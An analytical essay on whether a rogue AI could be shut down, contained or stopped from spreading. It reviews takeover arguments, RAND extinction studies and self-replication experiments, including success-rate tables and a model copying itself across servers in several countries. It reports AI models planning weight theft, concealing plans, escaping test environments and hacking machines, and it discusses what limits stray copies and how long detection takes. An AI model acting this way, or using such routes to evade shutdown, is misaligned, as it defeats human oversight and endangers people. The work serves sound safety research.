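# Could humanity contain or defeat a misaligned AI? The case that response would fail, and the case against it

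## The question, the terms and the argument in outline

People who warn that a future AI might turn dangerous are often asked why we can't just unplug it, since AI systems run on computers that people can switch off. Officials at the British Foreign Office put the question to Oliver Sourbut, who writes about AI and computer science, and he published his answer as *Can't we just unplug it?*. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company. Two days later, as IT Brew reported in *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep a kill switch, a mechanism that lets a person or an automatic process halt an AI system quickly.

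One argument against the reply is that the means of stopping a capable AI once it is loose are expensive, may not work and harm the people who use them. On this view, safety has to depend mainly on keeping such an AI from getting loose.

### What an AI system needs in order to run

The reply is right that an AI depends on physical things. The core of a modern AI system is a model, a program that turns an input such as a question or an image into an output. Training a model produces a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. To run the model, a computer has to load this file and carry out the calculations, which engineers call inference. For the largest models, this takes many specialised chips in a data centre, a building full of networked servers. The chips need electricity, and the system usually also needs a network to receive instructions and act on other computers.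 All of this is outside the user's phone, so switching the phone off does nothing to the AI that answers on it, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Weights, chips, electricity and a network are thus four places to intervene, each with a different effect. Cutting the power stops the computation but leaves the weights on disk, where anyone who restores the power can load them again. Destroying the chips also leaves the weights intact if a copy exists elsewhere. Cutting the network isolates the model, but it may go on running. Deleting the weights permanently stops the model only if nobody has another copy, and weights can be copied like any other file. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download (open-weight models), and no one can recall those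 copies. People who propose unplugging an AI assume that it is in one place and that someone there can cut the power.

Switching a system off also does not undo what it has already done. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, an opinion piece for businesses, describes a hypothetical AI agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so someone still has to find out whether the money has moved and whether the payment can be stopped.

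### Rogue AI, loss of control, prevention and response

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against its developers' and users' intentions and outside human control. This definition follows *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND. Many systems act against those intentions but remain under human control. An early version of one well-known chatbot sometimes threatened its users, which nobody had intended, but its developer could change it or take it offline. Misalignment is the usual word for a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what people intended, and it requires no malice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers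 moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Loss of control is more serious. Bengio and colleagues, whose report drew on advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, use the term for scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or ...". They leave aside what they call passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that their own control weakens without any system undermining it. Vermeer uses the term more loosely, for any event, however small, in which a system operates outside human control and contrary to intentions.

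The stricter definition counts only losses of control that are hard to reverse, so the difficulty of reversing them can't be presented as a finding. How often a rogue AI would get that far before someone stopped it is still an open empirical question. Under the looser definition, some losses of control may end within hours.

Prevention covers the measures that keep a rogue AI from arising or getting loose, such as training methods that produce fewer misaligned models or security that keeps weights from being copied out of a laboratory. Response covers everything people do afterwards. Policy documents often group the two together. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) lists rapid containment measures under the same heading as alignment work and the protection of weights. This does no harm in most planning, but the argument that response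 will fail and that people must therefore rely on prevention depends on distinguishing them.

A response has three parts that can succeed or fail separately. Containment stops a rogue AI from spreading and acting, eradication removes every working copy, and recovery repairs the damage and restores whatever people had to shut down. In Vermeer's analysis, which separates containment from eradication throughout, even a successful shutdown of the internet would only contain a rogue AI, and people would then have to organise the eradication without the internet.

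### Why ordinary things are hard to switch off

Much of the writing on AI and off switches is about motive. A system will often pursue its goal more successfully if it keeps running, which gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. Sourbut instead asks what makes anything hard to unplug, a quality he calls "un-unpluggability". He names six properties, most of which are found in things that do not resist being shut down.

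Rapidity and imperceptibility both concern time. Rapidity is a gain in power too fast for anyone to react to, and imperceptibility is a gain in power, or a harmful tendency, that people fail to see. Each can make up for the absence of the other. Astronomers who spot a meteorite early enough give everyone else time to prepare, while a person caught by a flash flood has no warning and can only try to react quickly.

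Engineers work hard to make services robust for their customers. They regard a single point of failure as a serious defect, and they plan for services to stay up even if somebody cuts the power to some of the machines. The spare capacity that keeps a service running also makes it hard to shut down deliberately, because anyone trying to do so has to find every point of failure and disable them all. Sourbut writes that it is unclear how to mitigate this problem.

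Dependence works differently, because it gives people a reason to oppose a shutdown. When people describe an organisation as too big to fail, they mean that its failure would take too much else down with it, including other people's livelihoods and comfort. Asking "can we unplug it?" therefore also means asking who "we" are. Sourbut expects dependence to be the first of the six to cause trouble with AI, through emotional attachment as much as through economics. Companies already face a small version of this problem. IT Brew notes that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that rely on it, and that when AI comes inside business software, it is unclear whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer decides to shut it down. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, found that experts in September 2026 were still considering who would decide to use an emergency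 stop.

Defence is the only property that involves pushing back, whether with weapons, cyberattacks, publicity or legal protection. The last property, which Sourbut calls expansionism, is growth and copying. He thinks it is the hardest to fight because it tends to bring the other properties with it. Something that copies itself is easy to overlook until it is suddenly widespread and has spare copies.

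Sourbut's best illustration is the cane toad, which he describes in a later essay on Australia. Early in the twentieth century, beetles were ruining the sugar crop, and someone proposed importing a South American toad to eat them. A few people objected but were overruled. The scheme's backers brought in about a hundred toads, bred from them and released the offspring. The beetles live at the top of the cane, and the toads climb and jump poorly, so the beetles stayed. The toads eat almost anything else and poison most of what tries to eat them. They spread across Queensland and into neighbouring states, and although they are not clever, no effort has pushed them back.

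Sourbut lists introduced species that spread out of control, but a traveller would not notice those that died out in their first winter. He also records an exception, the prickly pear, which spread widely until a moth that feeds on it brought it under control, with little harm to native plants. Replicators can sometimes be controlled, though here the control was another replicator, introduced on the same reasoning as the toads. The Australian record supports the modest claim that copying alone, without intelligence, can defeat a well-resourced response, but it does not establish a failure rate for software.

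### Three cases

Whether anyone could unplug a rogue AI depends heavily on where it is running and what else relies on it. Three cases cover most of what people have in mind.

In **Case A**, a rogue AI runs on known machines, such as those in its developer's own data centre. It can be shut down, and someone with the authority to do so knows how. The obstacles are human. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies are slow to turn off a source of revenue. They say that when developers saw models in tests planning to steal their own weights, they dismissed each incident as the model's incompetence or the product of a contrived test. They add that an AI smarter than people would have every incentive to conceal its plans until it had somewhere else to run, in which case the developer might learn of the problem only after the AI was already running elsewhere.

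In **case B**, copies are on many machines that nobody has listed. They might come from self-replication, in which an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help, or from people who took or downloaded the weights. The developer's off switch still works on the developer's own service, but not on the other copies. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, said in an interview covered in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* that AI systems can run on computing power outside American jurisdiction, or outside the control of whoever wants to stop them. Her view is milder than the headline, since she thinks emergency shutdowns at several layers would help with some problems and fail with others. Responders in case B could contain the copies without knowing whether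 they had eradicated them, because a working copy might remain on a disk somewhere.

**Case C: an AI built into essential systems and able to keep going without people.** Vermeer's most extreme case is an AI that is highly integrated with key systems, can affect the physical world as well as the digital one, and can survive without human maintainers. Integration and self-sufficiency are separate properties, and an AI could easily have the first without the second. Switching off an integrated AI would hurt people, because hospitals or power grids would go down with it. Waiting would not help against a self-sufficient AI, because it would no longer need anyone to replace its chips or keep its power stations running.

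The lettered cases need not occur in order. A company could create much of the difficulty of case C by selling an AI to banks and electricity networks through ordinary contracts, even if the company could still identify every machine running a copy.

### The argument in numbered steps

With those terms in hand, the argument goes as follows.

- **P1.** A capable rogue AI would be a hard opponent, able to plan, to conceal its activity and to work around the measures people took against it.
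- **P2.** It could be running beyond its developer's reach.
- **P3.** People would recognise the emergency, and act on it, too late.
- **P4.** Each available tool is unreliable against an AI that has spread.
- **P5.** The tools broad enough to reach it everywhere would badly hurt the people who used them.
- **C1.** So people cannot rely on response.
- **C2.** So they should rely mainly on prevention.

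The worry is about as old as computing. Bengio and colleagues trace it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Sourbut reached something close to C2 from his six properties, advising people not to build systems they cannot unplug. Vermeer's 2025 paper gave the most detailed technical version of the argument. It set out what would have to be true for three drastic measures to work: setting off nuclear explosions in space to disable electronics, shutting down the global internet, and using AI tools against the rogue AI.

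In what he calls a preliminary analysis, Vermeer considered only options with global reach that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice, against an AI already spread around the world or about to be. He left out cutting the power to data centres, dividing up networks, and trying to deter or persuade the AI. The paper therefore applies mainly to cases B and C. Vermeer says little about case A beyond remarking that cutting the power to a group of data centres would probably be better than a nuclear pulse where authorities can identify specific targets.

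Which premises matter most depends on the case. When the AI is on known machines, P2 is false by stipulation and P4 hardly applies, so the pessimist's argument depends almost entirely on P3. When there are unlisted copies, P2 is true by stipulation and the argument depends mainly on P4. P5 matters most when the AI is built into essential systems. It also supports P3, since people who know that a remedy will hurt them have a reason to wait for better evidence, and the delay helps an AI that copies itself. Experts who reject the whole argument usually reject one of its early premises. Bengio and colleagues report that some think AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, which contradicts P1, while others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time, which contradicts P3.

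Two of the steps are weaker than they look. One is the move from P4, which is about each tool on its own, to C1, which is about all of them together. Suppose three tools each had an even chance of stopping a rogue AI and their failures were independent. The chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. The numbers are invented, and independence is doubtful because an AI that can get around one measure may be able to get around the next for the same reason. Still, a defender of C1 has to argue that the tools fail together. Vermeer does consider layering them, and thinks the combination would constrain a rogue AI more than any single measure but might still not be enough.

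The move from C1 to C2 needs a further premise, that prevention can work, or at least work better than response. Vermeer does not supply this premise. He names several approaches to prevention but says that he has not tried to compare their value. He also does not give up on response, despite the weakness of today's tools. In his conclusions he stresses prevention but also calls for research into better countermeasures and for planning with other countries before any crisis begins.

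## What would make a capable AI a hard opponent, and what it would still depend on

Most arguments for P1 begin with an AI far cleverer than any human, which could out-plan anyone who tried to stop it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that the argument doesn't need this assumption. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he considered an AI that could do everything a person working remotely from a computer can do, but no more, and argued that enough copies of it could still defeat all of humanity.

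### Strength in numbers

Karnofsky sets aside the question of motive and asks who would win if people, for some odd reason, kept building AI systems that coordinated with one another to overthrow humanity. He defines defeat as the AIs being able to kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of humanity.

Karnofsky argues that developing a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so whoever trains the first human-level system will already have the machines to run a great many copies. He puts the number at several hundred million, each running for about a year, which he compares to between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and work out how to run on less computing power, so their numbers might reach the billions.

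All these copies would still be on servers that people could switch off. Karnofsky grants that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects a large population of them to find some way of securing property and machines against shutdown, for instance with the help of human allies, and to build up industry and weapons from there. He thinks keeping human-level AI rare would not remove the danger. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks" to describe a world still full of computers that a single escaped copy could use.

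One objection is that many companies and governments would have their own AIs, which would keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that if the AIs have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate, all that matters is the number of AIs and their resources compared with the number of people. But he assumes the coordination, and his only account of how it would come about is a footnote saying that AIs would have many ways to communicate, such as e-mail.

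AI systems that can communicate won't necessarily agree. Copies of one model might well pursue the same goal, since they share the same weights, but systems from rival developers might not. In that case, a large share of Karnofsky's several hundred million AIs would be working for the people trying to stop the rest. His argument makes a strong case that a united population of AIs would be a hard opponent, but a weaker case that a single misaligned model would be one when most other models still follow instructions.

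### Checking the calculation

The figure of several hundred million comes from two assumptions in another footnote. Karnofsky assumes that training the system takes 10³⁰ floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic on two numbers, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. He draws on a report by Ajeya Cotra, who used comparisons with biology to estimate what powerful AI would require. On these assumptions, the computation used for training could instead run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years, which is equivalent to running about 317 million copies for a year each.

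Both inputs are open to question. His figure for the computing power needed to run the AI is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and changing that figure alone to hers would reduce the total to about 32 million. His figure for training is about ten times the computing power she expected to be available in 2036, the year his example is set.

The number of copies depends on how much more computing power it takes to train a model than to run it, and recent models offer a way to check that ratio. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about two operations per token for each number it uses from its weights, and training it takes about six. The size of the model cancels out, so the computing power used to train a model is enough for it to write about three times as many tokens as it trained on. Moonshot AI,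 a Chinese developer, reported that it trained its 2025 model Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the same computing power would let the model write about 46.5 trillion. At ten tokens a second, which is several times the speed of ordinary speech, one copy would need nearly 150,000 years to write that many, so the same computing power could run about 150,000 copies for a year. Karnofsky's example has about 2,000 times as many.

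This rough estimate could be too high or too low. Developers now do more of their training by trial and error, which adds to the training budget, and a company with millions of customers has many more machines than one training run requires. But chips work less efficiently when a model is writing than when it is training. Current models also often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they act, so ten tokens a second may fall well short of one worker's output.

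Even 150,000 skilled workers who never sleep would match the staff of a very large technology company. They would be a formidable opponent in software, but hardly a rival civilisation. At today's ratio, Karnofsky's conclusion would depend almost entirely on the AIs' later growth, and to grow they would need chips that other people make and other customers want.

### A defeat nobody can describe in advance

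In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, without relying on numbers, that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, an AI much better than humans at nearly every kind of thinking. They also argue that nobody should expect to know beforehand how it would win. They compare this to a beginner playing the best chess program, who can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it. They add that people in Mexico who saw the first Spanish ships could not have guessed that the strangers carried sticks that killed at a distance. The book includes a fictional story of an AI taking over, but they offer it as an illustration and expect real events to go differently.

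Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* gives the rating of the strongest chess program, Stockfish, as 3545 and that of the best human player, Magnus Carlsen, as 2839. Under the standard rating formula, a player 706 points behind should expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(706/400)), or less than two points in a hundred games. This result is approximate because human and computer ratings come from separate pools of players, but we can still expect Stockfish to win without knowing which moves it would play.

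A bet on a chess program like Stockfish rests on its record in an enormous number of games, played under fixed rules with equal forces on each side. No such record exists for conflicts between humanity and a superintelligence, and the conditions would differ. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* changes only the starting position, leaving the superintelligence with its king and pawns against a full set of pieces. An ordinary player then wins easily by trading piece for piece. The rules could differ too. Chess players can see the whole board, and a program can look many moves ahead, whereas people outside the game often have to decide on limited information, as Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* points out. Some readers of that newsletter thought this too simple and brought up Go and StarCraft. StarCraft is the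 stronger counterexample, because its players cannot see the whole map and programs have still learned to play it very well.

The Mexican example shows that people can lose to something they could not have imagined, but it is weaker than it looks. The Spaniards were no cleverer than the Aztecs. They won because they had steel and gunpowder that others had spent centuries developing, carried smallpox, and fought alongside thousands of local allies. A new AI would have to acquire equivalent advantages.

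An argument that an AI would win can therefore have some force even if it names no method. It shows that people can't conclude that an AI would not win just because they can't think of how it would, and many people who feel safe are relying on that inference. But it doesn't establish how likely defeat is, how capable the AI would have to be, or how much it would need to control before it began. Nor does it help a planner choose between precautions, since anyone can answer every proposed defence by saying that a superintelligence would find a way round it. That answer is more convincing when defenders have only a list of attacks they have thought of than when a physical limit rules out whole classes of attack.

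A capable AI might still lack the resources to defeat humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a clever AI would not act against people until it had those resources, and would behave well while it gained them. Whether it could do so depends on how people grant access, and the main opposing view starts from that point.

### Intelligence and power

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the debate focuses on intelligence when power matters more. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically much the same as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. By that measure, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology.

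Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing without limit. They divide the path to disaster into two steps: growing capability gives AI systems power, and that power leads to a loss of control. They say writers who fear superintelligence have given up on preventing the first step and hope instead to make powerful systems behave well. Narayanan and Kapoor would block the first step by limiting what each system can reach, monitoring it, and building in devices that halt it when it crosses a set threshold.

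They also dispute the comparison between an AI and an unaided person, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. They make an exception for raw speed, which explains why a grandmaster adds almost nothing to a chess program, but they think few tasks outside games depend on it. Where one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep people in charge of the rest. They make a testable prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Changing someone's stated opinion would not count as such persuasion, and they discount an experiment in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway.

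Much of their case is that learning and change in the real world take time. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but that took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires trials on real people, and societies will not let anyone run those at unlimited speed. Organisations also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down. After Edison opened his first central power station, factories took nearly 40 years to become more productive as a result, since their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work to suit electric motors.

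Some of these brakes would not slow a rogue AI. It would not wait for a regulator's approval or for customers to change their habits, and it might not care whom its experiments hurt. Other brakes would slow anyone, because concrete takes time to set, experiments on living cells take as long as the cells take to grow, and a machine that needs a rare part has to wait for it. The contrast between AlphaZero and the self-driving car suggests that trouble will come first in work where attempts are quick, take few resources and are easy to score. Much hacking fits that description, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 took place entirely in software.

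The more serious problem with Narayanan and Kapoor's position is that they trust the market to keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. That works for errors that customers notice. But Karnofsky's AIs mostly behave well while they wait, so a company could give them more and more access and see only good results. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, saying that it involves classified capabilities and needs its own study. That is reasonable in an essay about the economy, but it excludes the systems that would most directly give an AI power.

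In a 2026 reply to their forecast of slow change, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The point is fair, but whether AI counts as a normal technology hardly matters for P1, which depends on how much access AI systems have when one of them goes wrong. Slow adoption would limit that access for a while.

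### Who would keep the machines running

An AI depends on people for its electricity and chips. Power stations need fuel and crews, data centres need cooling and repairs, and chips come from factories that depend on suppliers in many countries. People do nearly all of this work, so an AI would have to replace them before getting rid of them.

This requirement turned up in a RAND study by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, who, unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, insisted on a method. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* came out in May 2025, and Vermeer described the work for general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it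 would want to, and examined how it might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, not the collapse of society.

Extinction is a very high bar. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. The team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's nuclear warheads, which number 12,000 or more. They could not rule out extinction by engineered disease, though an AI would still have to reach the communities that cut themselves off. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, but the mass release of far stronger greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. The team counted this as a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis. However,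 The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes them as saying that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect".

From the three scenarios Vermeer and his colleagues drew four capabilities, all of which an AI would need:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- the ability to integrate with key cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that control physical equipment
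- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they help it and do not detect it

The third is on the list because killing most people would still leave survivors, and the AI would have to keep acting against them while society collapsed. By then the crews who ran the power stations would be dead or in hiding, so an AI that acted too early would shut itself down. The Sociable quotes the team as writing that, in the disease scenario, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

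All this concerns extinction, but a rogue AI could be a hard opponent without coming close to causing it. Karnofsky counts humanity as defeated even if people are alive but enslaved. An AI that only wanted to keep running would have good reason to leave the maintenance crews alone. A commenter on Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI already in control could take as long as it liked over whatever it planned next. If so, its dependence on people would affect the order of events more than the outcome. But the commenter assumes that the AI could gain control in the first place, which is the point in dispute.

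An AI that lost its electricity supply would stop once the batteries and generators ran out, but without spare parts it might last for years. Meta reported that a cluster of 16,384 chips training its Llama 3 model suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about 78 per cent of them traced to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. If every one of those faults had permanently destroyed a chip, which is certainly too pessimistic, the cluster would have lost 2 per cent of its chips in that time, or about 13 per cent in a year. A rogue AI with no one to repair its machines would get weaker, but too slowly to help people in the first weeks of an emergency.

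Robots could in time take over the repairs. In a paper for policymakers on robotics and advanced AI, RAND raised the possibility that millions of robots could be one software update away from serving a hostile AI. It urged governments to act before the technology is fully deployed, and added that existing good practice for computer-controlled machinery could reduce the risk if applied properly. But having many robots would not be enough to make an AI self-sufficient. They would have to do the whole range of work, from replacing a transformer to running a chip factory, and build and repair one another, often without the unwritten knowledge of experienced technicians. Nobody has shown robots keeping even one power station and its supply chain going without people.

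Until that changes, an AI needs human labour, but the workers don't have to know they are working for it. Power station crews don't know what most of their customers use the electricity for, and a technician who replaces a faulty server rarely asks what was running on it. People could use an AI's dependence against it only once they knew which machines it was running on and were willing to withhold power, parts or labour.

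### How far P1 holds in each case

A rogue AI on known machines (case A) may be brilliant and have hundreds of thousands of copies, but its opponents own the building and the electricity supply. It can win only if it escapes those machines or uses concealment or persuasion to keep its opponents from acting. P1 holds in this case until people recognise the AI as rogue, and largely fails after that.

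Copies on unlisted machines (case B) would be harder to stop, but they would be short of hardware. Karnofsky assumes an AI could use all the computing power that went into training it, whereas stray copies would have only what they could rent or steal. Most of them would be competing with the far larger number of AIs still working for their owners. The stray copies would be hard to find and remove, which is enough for P1. But Karnofsky's numbers don't show that they could overpower anyone while they stayed few and hidden, and growing would make them easier to notice.

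P1 holds most strongly in case C, partly by definition, since an AI that runs essential systems already has power in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. It holds more strongly still if the AI can do without people. An integrated AI that still needs human crews can do great harm, but it cannot let the society it depends on collapse, and its opponents can bargain or wait for a better moment. An AI that could also maintain and replace its own machines would not have that restraint. No such AI exists, and building one would take robots, factories and power supplies that people would have to provide or fail to notice it acquiring.

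## Whether an AI could run beyond its developer's reach

P2 depends on how easily an AI could get from its developer's own machines (case A) to machines that nobody has listed (case B). To make that move, the AI would need computers elsewhere that could run it, and its weights would have to reach them.

### How much hardware one copy needs

Karnofsky relied on the gap between the computing power needed to train a model and to run it, but training also takes more hardware. To finish training within months, a developer divides the work among thousands of specialised chips called accelerators. For every number in the weights, the chips must also keep extra values in memory to work out how to adjust that number. Running the finished model requires only enough memory for the weights and some working space for the text in progress.

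The largest version of Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 405 gigabytes (GB). Six of the accelerators in Meta's training cluster, each with 80 GB of memory, could hold them. That is about one in every 2,700 accelerators in the cluster.

Bigger models need more accelerators, but the number stays small. Mistral Large 4, from the French developer Mistral AI, has a published size of 1.05 trillion parameters, which take up 1,050 GB at one byte each. Holding them requires at least eight accelerators with 141 GB of memory each, which leaves 78 GB of working space. Manufacturers commonly put eight accelerators in a single server, which draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, roughly as much as an electric shower. A company needs many of these servers to handle millions of customers, but a copy of the model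 working for itself could manage with one.

Suitable chips are plentiful. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, said in October 2025 that the company had sold about four million Hopper accelerators, a generation that includes models with 80 GB and 141 GB of memory. Even if they all had only 80 GB, and each copy of the 1.05-trillion-parameter model therefore needed fourteen, they could hold about 285,000 copies. Nvidia has sold millions of newer chips since.

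Ownership is much more concentrated. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft alone bought 485,000 Hopper chips in 2024. Anyone searching for a stray copy of a very large model could therefore start with a fairly short list of companies, all of which record who rents what. But those companies have many customers and don't normally inspect what each one runs, so a copy that paid its bills could look like any other customer.

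### How the weights could get there

An open-weight model's weights are public, so P2 is true from the day of release. The developer may have trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone with the weights can train that behaviour out.

The weights of most leading models are secret, so such a model could run beyond its developer's reach only if someone stole the weights or the AI itself moved them off the developer's servers. An agent can act on a distant machine while its model still runs on those servers, and the developer can then stop the agent by stopping the model. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026 therefore does not by itself put an AI out of reach. Air and colleagues make a similar distinction about Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American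 developer Anthropic. The model found real security flaws and got out of a test environment but did not copy its weights anywhere.

In 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, named a distinct class of threat, "rogue replication", in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. AI companies were already familiar with the idea. Anthropic's safety policy had initially listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards.

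The companies have since given replication less weight. In late 2024 Anthropic reduced it to a "checkpoint", which did not require the stricter safeguards, and in 2026 it dropped the ability from that set of thresholds. OpenAI moved replication from the risks it tracks to those it only researches, so a high score no longer holds up a release. Poor results can't explain the change. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that success on its replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The companies may still have had good reasons, since a model able to replicate might reach one of their other thresholds first.

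### What the tests have found

RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues at the Institute published in 2025, divides replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing them on new hardware, and persisting there. On 15 of the 20 kinds of task, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Allowing ten tries is generous, because an AI might be caught on its first. The researchers scored each task separately, so a model could do well on most of them and still be unable to carry out the whole sequence.

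That was roughly the state of the evidence when Bengio and colleagues assessed it in February 2026. They concluded that models could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks that cloud companies require of new customers. In a laboratory, at least one model had copied what it took to be its own weights to a new server, but they wrote that the gap between such demonstrations and robust persistence "remains large". They also judged that agents lost track of longer tasks and so could not yet work alone for long enough. The replication results they showed were for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, both about a year old or more by then.

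Three months later, Air and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research tested the whole sequence at once. They told an agent on one machine to break into a second, which they had deliberately made vulnerable, and to set up a working copy of a model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The open-weight models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model instead.

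| Model tested | What it copied | Working copies, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | a Qwen model | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | a Qwen model | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | a Qwen model | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | a Qwen model | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | a Qwen model | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | a Qwen model | 12 of 36 (33%) |
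| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | itself | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | itself | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The samples are small, so with 16 successes in 48 runs, the true rate for Qwen3.6-27B could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 47 per cent. Even so, the rise from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, in nine months, is far too large to be chance. Leaving out refusals raises the rates, but it makes sense here because a rogue AI would not refuse the task. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of its 124 runs.

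Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make further copies. Starting from successful copies of the largest Qwen model, they recorded 10 successes in 114 attempts on a second machine and, excluding refusals, 6 in 94 on a third. In a separate demonstration, they gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a server in Canada and did not intervene again. It copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it. One successful chain shows that this is possible but is little evidence of how often it would work.

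These results make part of the February assessment out of date. Models can now carry out the whole technical sequence, at least in easy conditions, and agents can keep working on longer tasks. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of task agents can complete had doubled every seven months on average since 2019, while Air and colleagues cite a 2026 METR estimate of roughly every four months.

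This work does not test the judgement about identity checks, because the agents took over machines and did not have to rent any. Nobody tried to remove the copies once they were running, either. Answering a request in a laboratory shows that a copy works, but surviving for a month while its owner, a cloud company and the police look for it would be much harder.

### What would hold a stray copy back

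The machines in the May experiment were easy targets. Each had a single simple flaw and none of the defences a real company would normally use, and the agent could gain access to the whole machine more directly than it usually could on a real one. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack. Outside the experiment, an AI would first have to find machines that were vulnerable, reachable and equipped with suitable accelerator chips, which only a small fraction of servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main bottleneck. On the other hand, the researchers did not train any of the models for the task or tune the software around them, and doing either might have raised the success rates.

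Whether the copies multiplied would depend on how many new ones each made before somebody removed it. At the 9 per cent success rate on the second machine, a copy would need about eleven attempts on average to produce one more. A successful replication took between 30 and 60 minutes, so if failed attempts took no longer, eleven attempts would take at most eleven hours. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder. On those figures, the copies would multiply easily until they ran short of undefended machines with accelerators, and that shortage would limit their growth long before the speed of copying did.

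Stolen computing power is also unreliable. Accelerators are expensive, so their owners tend to notice when someone else is using them. Large file transfers and sudden jumps in chip use leave traces, although both are routine at companies that work with AI. An owner who restarts or wipes a machine may remove a copy of the AI without knowing what it was.

An AI could try to run copies of itself beyond its developer's reach by renting machines with money it had earned or stolen. Fraud is hard to eliminate, but cloud companies can refuse customers they can't identify, and governments could require them to. Renting more machines would also leave more accounts and payments to trace. Authorities might therefore keep the number of copies low even if they couldn't shut down the last few.

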